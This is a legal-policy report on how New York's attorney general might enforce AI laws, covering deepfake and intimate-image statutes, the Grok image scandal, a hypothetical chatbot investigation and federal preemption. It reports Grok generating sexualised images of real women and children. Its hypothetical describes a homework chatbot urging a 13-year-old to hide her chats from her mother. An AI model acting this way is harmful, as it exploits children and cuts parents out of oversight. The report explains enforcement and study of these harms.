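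A seller has to disclose only if it has "actual knowledge" that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer. This could be the Act's weakest point. Suppose a shoe company's advertising agency uses an AI-made runner without telling the company. The company has no duty to disclose because it did not know. The agency knew, but it could argue that the duty was never its own because it sells advertising, not shoes. The attorney general could reply that the agency deals in a service and created the advertisement, but the Act refers to advertisements for "such property or service", which seems to mean the advertiser's own. Neumann (2026), in *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, also found several provisions open to interpretation.

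The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. A company that ran 20 different unlabelled advertisements would owe $96,000 if a judge counted each as a violation, a small sum for a national brand. The Act does not name an enforcer, but McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* says the lack of an express private right of action suggests that the attorney general or another state authority would enforce it. James listed the Act among her office's powers when she announced the ASSET unit. Her staff may need production records to prove a violation, because a good synthetic performer looks like a real actor.

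### Intimate images shared without consent

New York's criminal law on intimate images, section 245.15 of the Penal Law, covers real pictures and those "created or altered by digitization", including realistic AI-made ones. Under the text published by FindLaw, a person commits the offence by intentionally sharing an image of someone identifiable, with intent to harm the victim's emotional, financial or physical welfare. The person sharing it must also have known, or had reason to know, that the victim did not consent. The offence is a class A misdemeanour, which carries up to 364 days in jail, and district attorneys normally prosecute it.

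Victims can bring civil cases under two sections of the Civil Rights Law. Section 52-b lets them sue an individual who shared an image, or threatened to, in order to harass, annoy or alarm them (New York State Senate, *Private right of action for unlawful dissemination or publication*, 2024). Section 52-c covers AI-made and other fabricated sexual material (Public.Law, *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C*). It also lets victims sue companies, and they do not have to prove a motive. Labelling the material as fake is no defence, and only a signed agreement in plain language counts as consent.

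Suppose a man takes a colleague's holiday photo from her public profile, uses an AI tool to remove her clothes, and posts the result. The criminal law covers the image, but a prosecutor has to prove that he meant to harm her, and he may claim that he only wanted to amuse his friends. He would not have committed this offence if he had kept the image to himself. He also would not have committed it if the tool had put her in a bikini, because the offence requires a naked intimate part or sexual conduct.

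Her civil case could also be difficult. Section 52-b applies to an image "taken" when the victim expected it to remain private, and her holiday photo was public. She could answer that the legislature would not have mentioned AI-made images if it meant to exclude most of them. Section 52-c avoids that problem but defines sexually explicit material as part of an "audio visual work", and the man could argue that a single still picture is not one. Her case would be much easier if the fake were a video.

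Under section 52-b, she can also ask a court to order a website to remove the image permanently, without proving why anyone posted it. She would still have to show she expected the image to remain private. Under both sections, she has three years from publication to sue, or one year from when she discovered the publication or should have, whichever is later.

If the colleague were 15, prosecutors could consider much more serious charges. The New York Criminal Lawyer Blog's *Applying NY's Revenge Porn "Digitization" Language to CSAM Crimes* warns that calling an image fake may no longer work as a defence to several offences involving sexual images of children.

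None of these provisions expressly gives the attorney general the power to sue. Fox-Sowell reported that ASSET would help enforce the laws on intimate images, which probably meant assisting prosecutors or using the office's general powers. The office could, for example, bring a section 63(12) case for repeated illegality against a website that makes money by publishing such images. If it relied on the criminal provision, it might have to prove that the business meant to harm the victims, but the owners may have cared only about profit. A deception claim would be simpler if the website had falsely promised to remove images on request.

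### The federal Take It Down Act

Victims can often get an image removed faster under federal law. Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. This covers both real pictures and "digital forgeries" made with AI. The FTC enforces the requirement and can seek penalties of $53,088 per violation. The Act gives state attorneys general no such power, so a New Yorker's complaint about an unanswered request goes to the FTC, which runs a website for that purpose.

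The duty applies to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). It may therefore not cover an app that makes a fake nude and sends it only to the person who asked for it. The victim also has to find the image before she can ask for its removal, and if someone crops it slightly and posts it again, she may have to make a new request.

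Shortly before the deadline, the FTC wrote to more than a dozen companies, including X, Meta and TikTok, reminding them to comply (FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026)). As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced a case against a platform.

Federal prosecutors enforce the Act's criminal provisions against the people who post images. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years in prison in September 2026, the first sentence in a case under the Act. His crimes also included threats of violence against many victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for posting one image.

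### Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025 Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, let all users of its chatbot Grok generate and edit images. People soon used Grok to undress real women and children in photos and posted the results on X, Musk's social media platform.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives the period as eight days, and the Minnesota attorney general gives it as 11. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice, the New York Times reported 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, of which at least 41%, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. "Sexualised" is a broader category than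 "nude", so New York's criminal law would not cover all of these images even if a prosecutor could prove intent to harm.

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and xAI restricted the image tools to paying users. In mid-January Bonta opened an investigation and sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images (Insurance Journal's *California Attorney General Issues Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026)).

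New York's response was milder. Later that month, James and 34 other attorneys general wrote to xAI, according to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content* (2026). The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) reported that they asked how the company would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people on X decide whether Grok could edit their content. xAI had already taken some steps that seemed to reduce the number of images. No New York lawsuit over the images had become public by early December.

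On 15 January Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over altered images of her. They allegedly included a photo of her at 14, fully dressed, which someone had changed to show her in a bikini. Her claims include defective design and negligence (MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026)). Those two claims do not depend on whether an image meets the definitions in New York's laws on intimate images. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service barred her from suing in New York. At the end of April she was asking the Texas court to dismiss that suit, according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026).

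Minnesota banned the technology itself. Its law against AI tools that "nudify" pictures passed with only one vote against and took effect on 1 August 2026. xAI sued five days earlier, but a federal judge twice refused to block the law while the case continues, the second time on 4 September. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the judge found that the public interest strongly favoured the state and that xAI had waited too long to claim an emergency. The rulings did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned nudification apps but argued that Minnesota's ban is so broad that it violates free speech.

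On 23 November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, X and SpaceX Super Intelligence under their consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. According to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), the complaint also cites Grok's published instructions to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" as necessarily meaning that a person was underage. In January X announced changes to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Virginia calls X's statements about these changes false or misleading because users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website.

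Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, an injunction and the companies' profits from the conduct. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" misused Grok, and that the people who make such images should be prosecuted. Neither suit has reached trial.

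James could bring much the same deception claim under section 349. New York's newer ban on unfair practices probably took effect too late to cover the images Grok made in December and January. It would apply to later conduct, and the two states allege that Grok can still produce sexualised images of people who have not consented.

A bill that Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced on 10 August would also give the attorney general a more direct power. It would prohibit operators from letting users nudify pictures of identifiable people, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The attorney general could seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, and victims could sue too. The bill exempts software that requires technical skill from the user, which would protect ordinary photo editors. It would apply to a tool even if its users never post the images, a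 situation existing laws mostly don't cover.

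## How would the unit investigate an AI product, and does it have the means?

Nearly all the laws above depend on evidence that only the company holds, such as chat logs, test results and records of design decisions. A hypothetical case shows how the ASSET unit might get it. In autumn 2027, when the minors' chatbot law will be in force whichever start date applies, a mother in Syracuse reads her 13-year-old daughter's conversations with a homework chatbot. The girl had mentioned that her friends were ignoring her, and the chatbot had suggested that she keep her chats with it secret from her mother. A small company sells the chatbot and runs it on a large developer's model.

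### From complaint to subpoena

The mother sends screenshots to the attorney general's complaints website. An investigator first checks whether the law applies. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars, among other features, encouraging users to keep their interactions with a chatbot secret. The company may claim the exemption for single-purpose research or technical tools, but the screenshots that suggest a violation also undermine that claim, because they show the chatbot discussing a girl's friendships.

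Screenshots are easy to crop or fake, so the investigator asks the family to download the full chat history. This also avoids a dispute with the company over the girl's privacy.

The office then sends a *preservation letter*, which tells the company to keep evidence because a lawsuit may follow. The letter is not a court order, but a judge can penalise a company that destroys evidence after receiving one, for example by assuming that the lost material would have hurt its case. Many systems delete logs automatically, so the letter should name the chats, the version of the model that answered, the safety filters and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). The office should also send a letter to the model's developer.

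A letter that is too broad would create its own privacy problem. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep even chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI objected that complying would break its promises to those users. The office could limit its letter to New York users of the homework chatbot over a few months.

The next step is a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. The chatbot law does not mention subpoenas, but section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general issue them when investigating repeated fraud or illegality (Justia, *NY Exec L § 63*, 2025). The company can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena, and the office can ask the judge to enforce it. *Prestige Sewing Stores of Queens Inc v Lefkowitz* (Cetient) involved both requests.

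The office usually has the advantage in disputes over its subpoenas. In a decision published by Leagle, about magazine renewal notices, a New York court held that subpoenas prompted by complaints were within the attorney general's "broad authority". New York's highest court had already ruled in *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988) that a company challenging a subpoena has to show that the material is plainly irrelevant to any proper inquiry, or that the inquiry is bound to find nothing.

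| Records to request | What they could show | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | How often the chatbot encouraged secrecy | Other families' chats are private |
| Safety tests | Whether the company knew of the problem before launch | The tests covered an older version |
| Design decisions, including the system prompt | Whether the behaviour followed from an instruction such as "be the student's best friend" | Trade secrets |
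| Internal messages | Who knew, and what they did about it | Some are confidential legal advice |
| Contract with the model's developer | Who could have changed the behaviour | The developer holds the important records |

The most serious objection concerns other families' chats. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, limits what communications providers may give the government without a warrant, and whether it covers chatbot logs is unsettled. The office could ask for a random sample with names and identifying details removed. In November 2025 a judge in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats in roughly that form. But a child who has described her school and family may still be identifiable after her name is removed.

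### Testing with accounts that pose as children

Investigators can also pose as 13-year-olds, open accounts and talk to the chatbot. New Mexico's attorney general used decoy accounts of this kind before suing Meta in 2023.

Such tests are unusually valuable under the chatbot law. The law protects every New York user whose age the operator has not properly checked, so a chatbot's conversation with a 40-year-old investigator can be a violation. The investigator has to be in New York, though. A test run from California would show how the product behaves but would not itself reveal a violation. The tests also have to go through the company's own app, because the underlying model may behave differently without the system prompt and filters.

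A chatbot can give different answers to the same message, so a few attempts prove little. If this one encourages secrecy in 2% of conversations like the girl's, an investigator who runs ten has only an 18% chance of seeing it. With 150 conversations, the chance rises to 95%. For the same reason, a company offers only weak evidence when it says its engineers tried ten times and could not reproduce the problem. Over 50,000 such conversations, a 2% rate means 1,000 children told to keep a secret. A measured rate would help the office answer the argument that one stray sentence is not a "design feature".

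Updates are harder to deal with because, by the time the subpoena arrives, the company may have rewritten the system prompt and the developer may have replaced the model. Tests of the new version show only what the chatbot does now. If the developer kept the old model and the company kept its old settings, an expert can recreate the earlier version and test it. If not, the unit has to rely on the logs and on what employees remember.

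The company may also say that it does not control the model. As the operator, it is still responsible for what it provides to users. It chose the system prompt and could have added a filter. But it may not know how the developer trained the model, and the office would need a second subpoena to find out. If the developer's tests had shown the same behaviour, the investigation could turn to whether the developer warned its customers.

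An experienced consumer fraud investigator can handle the complaint, the interviews and most of the documents, but a specialist knows which other records ought to exist. For example, the company's engineers might have compared two chatbot personalities and kept the one that students talked to for longer. An investigator who searched the company's email for "secrecy" would miss that experiment, while a specialist would ask for its results. A specialist could also tell whether the company's safety tests resembled real conversations with children. The office needs someone who can explain the results to a judge and defend them under cross-examination. That may have to be an outside expert, because a company would attack a witness who works for the office suing it.

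### Settlement or suit

If the evidence is good, the most likely result is a settlement. Under section 63(15), the office can accept an *assurance of discontinuance*, a promise to stop the unlawful conduct, instead of suing. If the company breaks the promise, evidence of the breach counts as initial proof that it violated the underlying law, which the company then has to rebut.

For the homework chatbot, a useful settlement would require the company to remove the behaviour, check users' ages before offering any barred feature, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. It could also require the company to have a way to withdraw a faulty version quickly. James and 41 other attorneys general asked for such recall procedures in their December 2025 letter to 13 chatbot companies, according to Morristown Minute.

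If the company refuses to settle, the office can sue, and its subpoena power under section 63(12) continues after it files suit. A defendant has less access to the state's records, because in a civil enforcement case the law does not treat the attorney general as having control of other agencies' documents. To show that state education officials had known about the chatbot for years, for example, the company would have to request the records from those officials.

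### Can a court order a company to destroy its model?

The chatbot law's provision for destroying algorithms follows a remedy that the Federal Trade Commission has used in several cases:

- In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceived Facebook users to get their data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.
- In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled claims that it had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. It had to delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos.
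- In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without proper parental consent.
- In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete photos from its face recognition system, along with models made from them.

These orders are weaker precedents than they look. The last three were settlements, and Cambridge Analytica, which had gone bankrupt, did not contest its case, so the agency did not have to defend the remedy against a company that wanted to keep its model. The orders also covered specialised products. If a developer had trained a general model on some children's chats, a judge would probably hesitate to order the destruction of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and serves millions of people. Researchers have methods for removing the influence of particular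 data from a model without retraining it, but none is fully reliable.

Such an order is also hard to check. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, but a company could overlook a copy or keep a newer model that it had trained on the deleted model's answers. Nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

In the Syracuse case, the company obtained the girl's messages when she typed them into its app, which is not unlawful in itself. The office would have a much stronger claim if the company had trained on her chats without the consent that the Child Data Protection Act probably requires. The office could also argue that anything she disclosed after the chatbot urged secrecy was a gain from the violation. Even then, the small company could destroy only what it had built, perhaps a filter or a customised version of the model. The large developer's original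 model would be unaffected unless it had also been trained on the chats.

### The appeal to AI workers

An employee who had seen the failed safety tests could save the office months of work. On 17 September 2026, two months before announcing the unit, James urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, where they can stay anonymous. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), from FingerLakes1.com, reported that the appeal was open to anyone with relevant inside knowledge and named no company or investigation. The appeal covered possible violations of state and federal law, including the RAISE Act, the SHIELD Act and the federal law on computer hacking. An anonymous tip would be weak evidence in court, but investigators could use it to work out which test report to request.

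The RAISE Act itself no longer protects workers who respond. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original version barred developers from retaliating against employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the company or the attorney general, but the March 2026 amendments removed that section. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, still protects some employees from such retaliation and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

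New York workers therefore have to rely mainly on section 740 of the Labor Law, which applies to every industry. According to the text published by FindLaw, it covers current and former employees and individual contractors. It protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if they are mistaken. Workers who face retaliation have two years to sue. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, as well as punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously.

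Before going to a public body, the worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. One exception covers conduct that could endanger a minor, so an engineer at the homework company could probably go straight to James's office. An engineer worried about weak encryption would usually have to tell a supervisor first, unless they had good reason to think the supervisor would hide the problem, or already knew about it and would do nothing.

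*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a common criticism of whistleblower laws in 2024. They complained that ordinary laws protected reports of illegal conduct, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. New York's Section 740 partly addresses this criticism by also covering legal but dangerous conduct. But it requires the danger to be "specific", which could exclude a worker who fears that a future model might help someone make a weapon.

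Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave another reason, which she denies. Under section 740, an employer has a defence if it acted on grounds unrelated to the report. Many AI workers are in California, where New York's protection may not apply. California's attorney general can receive their reports of catastrophic risk, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

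### Staff and money

The office had not published the unit's headcount or budget by early December 2026, so it is impossible to say how many cases like the Syracuse one the unit could handle. Each case would need at least a lawyer, an investigator and a technical specialist for months, and a suit against a company like OpenAI would need many more people. Good AI engineers can earn far more at the companies the unit will investigate.

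The unit will also be busy with the RAISE Act from the start, so its specialists may have little time for chatbots in the first half of 2027. Cooley noted that the final act dropped a requirement for annual independent audits. Those audits would have given the office evidence that it did not have to gather itself.

DIGIT, which receives the reports required by the Act, has more secure funding because large developers pay fees towards its costs. It can share their reports with the attorney general, but they concern catastrophic risks and would not help with a homework chatbot. The attorney general cannot easily fund the unit from settlements either. According to Justia, state law generally bars settlement terms that give the office control over how the money is spent. However, an assurance of discontinuance can include the reasonable costs of the investigation.

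The unit can get some of what it lacks from the rest of the office and from outside researchers. The Bureau of Internet and Technology has years of experience with data cases, and the office had subpoenaed OpenAI and questioned Instacart before the unit existed. Universities and non-profit groups also test chatbots, although the office would have to repeat their tests carefully before relying on them in court.

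The latest national survey, by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, covers how state governments manage their own use of AI. Fox-Sowell reported in November that at least 46 states had someone in charge of AI initiatives, while 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge. The survey did not measure whether attorneys general can investigate companies, so it is of little use in judging the unit's capacity.

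### How other states do it

Attorneys general elsewhere have taken on AI cases with and without a dedicated unit. California's attorney general has had a privacy unit since 2012 and began building an AI oversight programme in early 2026. Its November complaint against OpenAI makes detailed allegations about failures during testing, which suggests that the office can already handle technical evidence.

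Texas set up a large privacy and security team in 2024. That September, the state settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised fewer than one severe error per 100,000 summaries, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures. The case is a good model for a small unit because the state challenged one measurable claim under an ordinary consumer law.

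States can also investigate a company jointly, so one office can hire the expert while another reviews documents. In November 2025 the Attorney General Alliance, an organisation of state attorneys general, announced a bipartisan AI task force led by Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah. Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* describes the task force's roles as keeping members informed about AI, developing basic safeguards for the industry, and giving states a standing forum to coordinate.

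The task force is not an enforcement team and has no subpoena power of its own. Its partners, OpenAI and Microsoft, have expertise in AI systems that helps officials who are learning, but several states have since sued OpenAI. An office preparing a case would be unwise to discuss its testing methods where a possible defendant might hear about them. For the Syracuse investigation, a private agreement with two or three other states whose children use the same chatbot would probably be more useful than the task force.

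## Can federal law or the courts block this work?

By early December 2026, no federal suit against New York's chatbot laws or the RAISE Act had appeared in the news. But companies and the Justice Department have challenged AI laws in other states, and a trade group is suing New York over its social media rules. A challenger could argue that federal law overrides New York's, that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, that a 1996 law shields internet companies, or that New York is regulating business in other states.

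### What the executive order can do

Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called *preemption*. This applies to acts of Congress and to regulations that an agency makes under powers Congress gave it. An executive order only instructs the president's own officials, so President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 on state AI laws left all of those laws in force, as the law firm Taft noted in *Executive Order 14365*.

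The White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs the US attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light national regulation. The task force has to persuade a judge that a law is invalid, because it cannot suspend the law itself.

The order's funding provisions could put more pressure on New York. States with "onerous" AI laws are to lose some federal broadband funding, and agencies must consider making other grants conditional on a state's agreement not to enforce such laws. If New York signed such an agreement, the ASSET unit could be unable to enforce a law that no court had struck down. New York could challenge the condition in court, because agencies need authority from Congress to impose one.

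The order's exception for child safety applies only to the legislation that Trump's advisers were to draft, which was not to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety. The task force can still challenge the 2026 minors' chatbot law. In August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's case against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The judge still refused to block the ban, which protects adults as well as children.

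Lawsuits can push a state to weaken its AI law even without a ruling. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had decided the cases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is probably right about policy statements, because they aren't binding. The commission's theory also fits New York's chatbot rules poorly. The executive order called for the commission to address state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, but a rule that stops a chatbot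 from claiming to have feelings makes its outputs more truthful.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could preempt New York's laws directly, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Later proposals have been narrower. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reported that the draft targeted laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. That wording threatened the RAISE Act much more than the chatbot laws, which mostly concern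 how finished products interact with users. But a chatbot company could have argued that a ban on "design features" regulates development.

On 23 July the two representatives introduced a bill developed from the draft, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would set national rules on catastrophic risk for the largest developers and bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50. Most of the unit's work outside frontier models would therefore survive, but the RAISE Act, which is largely about transparency and incident reports, might not. Broadband Breakfast also questioned whether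 the exceptions would hold if courts read "developer" broadly.

The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Trahan is already working on different terms. Her outline of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control both chambers from January, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith pointed out in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). This helps the RAISE Act, although Trump could veto a bill that leaves it in place.

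### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment limits how far a state can restrict speech. It plainly covers a novel, but courts have not settled how it applies to text that no person wrote or chose.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case over a 14-year-old's suicide, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the family's claims. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes this defence. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. But she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, so the ruling was only a partial defeat for chatbot companies. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could decide the First Amendment question, and none appears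 to have decided it since.

The companies have a good First Amendment argument. The amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, and a teenager who asks a chatbot about evolution receives ideas no matter who wrote the sentences. Developers also shape what a model will say through training and written instructions, somewhat as an editor shapes a magazine.

New York could answer that a company isn't expressing anything through a sentence it didn't write or foresee. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing only for herself, similarly suggested that a platform that leaves its content decisions to an AI tool may have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection.

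In August 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's law on addictive feeds, finding that a feed personalised for a minor is a "mirror" of the user's own interests and not free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The ruling also helps New York a little, but the comparison is limited because a chatbot composes new sentences, while a feed arranges other people's posts. New York would be wise to defend its laws on the assumption that chatbot output is speech.

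### Notices, bans and age checks

On that assumption, the result depends heavily on the kind of rule. Under *strict scrutiny*, a state must show that its law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most laws fail. *Intermediate scrutiny* requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. Courts are more lenient still towards rules that require businesses to disclose facts.

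| Kind of rule | Usual test | Recent result elsewhere | New York counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual notice | Lenient | None found for chatbots | "Not human" notice |
| Warning about disputed health effects | Often strict | Colorado's law halted, November 2025 | None in the chatbot laws |
| Ban on particular content | Usually strict | Arkansas's law blocked, December 2025 | Flattery, opinions |
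| Age check for sexual material | Intermediate | Texas's law upheld, June 2025 | Explicit role-play |
| Age check for other speech | Disputed | Nebraska's blocked and Ohio's allowed, June 2026 | Most other barred features |

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". In 2001 the federal appeals court that covers New York applied the test to labels on light bulbs containing mercury. A notice that the user is not talking to a human is clearly factual. A company might fairly object that *Zauderer* concerned advertising, while a reminder in the middle of a conversation interrupts speech, but one short sentence every three hours is a small interruption.

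Health warnings are more contentious. The Colorado judge applied strict scrutiny to a rule that made social media companies tell minors about social media's supposed effects on their health (Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025)). NetChoice cited that case when it sued New York on 13 November 2026 over mental health warnings on social media, arguing that the state was forcing companies "to speak the state's preferred message" (Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). New York could lose this suit and still keep its chatbot notice, unless the judge's reasoning also covered factual notices.

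In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the leading case on age checks, the Supreme Court voted six to three in June 2025 to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that intermediate scrutiny was enough because minors have no right to that material and the burden on adults was incidental. The ruling supports requiring an age check before a chatbot offers explicit role-play, but gives much less support to requiring one before a chatbot offers praise, which minors generally have a right to hear.

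Lower courts disagree about age checks on ordinary social media. In June 2026 a judge blocked Nebraska's age verification and parental consent rules, finding that they probably violated the rights of users and companies. The judge left in place a rule giving parents a dashboard to monitor a child's account (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)). The same month, an appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors. Masnick objected in *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit's Ohio Social Media Ruling* (2026) that the judges had relied on horror stories and ignored evidence that the picture is more complicated.

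New York's check is lighter than these in one way. An adult who refuses it can still use the chatbot without the barred features, while one who refuses the Texas check cannot enter the website.

NetChoice's suit against the SAFE for Kids Act targets New York's rules on personalised feeds and overnight alerts, according to FingerLakes1.com's *NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules* (2026). A ruling on the act's age-check methods would matter more to the ASSET unit, because the chatbot law uses the same methods.

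### The bans on flattery and personal opinions

New York's restriction on flattery is probably harder to defend than its restrictions on the other eleven features. The law may stop a chatbot from telling a girl that her poem is wonderful, but it lets the chatbot call the poem dull. A company would argue that this is viewpoint discrimination, which courts almost never allow.

It would also challenge the evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the studies showed that the games were correlated with aggression, not that they caused it. New York could cite experiments that test cause and effect, but they involved adults and found mixed results. The vagueness of the word "sycophancy" is a separate problem, because the Constitution requires a law to give fair warning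 of what it prohibits, and courts are stricter about this when the law affects speech.

New York's best reply is that it regulates a product designed to flatter a child whatever the child writes, so the chatbot can still praise a good poem. A judge might accept that distinction, especially if the attorney general had put it in a regulation, but the law's text does not mention deserved praise.

The ban on personal opinions is easier to defend. A language model has no personal life on which to base an opinion, so claiming to have one arguably misleads the user about the product, and states may prohibit misleading commercial claims. The chatbot can also give the same advice in neutral terms, so the child loses very little information. The defense is weaker when a 17-year-old who knows he is talking to a machine asks which of two films it prefers, because the ban still applies even though nobody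 is deceived.

The closest precedent, a ruling on an Arkansas law, is discouraging for New York. The law barred social media platforms from using features they knew could cause certain harms, and a judge found that it "prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its plainly legitimate sweep" (Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025)). A company could make a similar argument against New York's bill by citing The Business Council's complaint that early versions would cover educational and research tools that benefit minors every day.

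But New York's law also bars encouraging suicide and producing sexual material for children, and the state has much stronger power to ban those. Under *Moody*, anyone asking a court to strike down a whole law has to address everything it covers, including the parts that are easy to defend. A careful challenger would therefore attack only the flattery ban.

The timing of a lawsuit may also count against a company. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised the Minnesota judge for counting a delay of almost three months against xAI in a free speech case. New York's governor signed the minors' chatbot law on 28 October, so a company that waits until late January to sue may face the same objection. If it sues sooner, the state could argue there is no emergency because the attorney general has announced a June start.

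### Does Section 230 cover a model's own words?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as its provider. Section 230 therefore generally protects a forum from liability for a lie that a member posts, but not for one that the forum wrote itself.

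If a chatbot tells a girl to keep their chats secret from her mother, the company seems responsible at least "in part" for that sentence, because its system produced it and no website author wrote it to her. The company could argue that its model only rearranges text written by others and responds to what the user types, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites. Character.AI could also point out that users wrote its characters' descriptions.

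At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect generative AI, because AI that writes poetry goes beyond selecting other people's content. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, have also said that it should not protect generative AI. But courts are not bound by a judge's question at a hearing or a legislator's later recollection.

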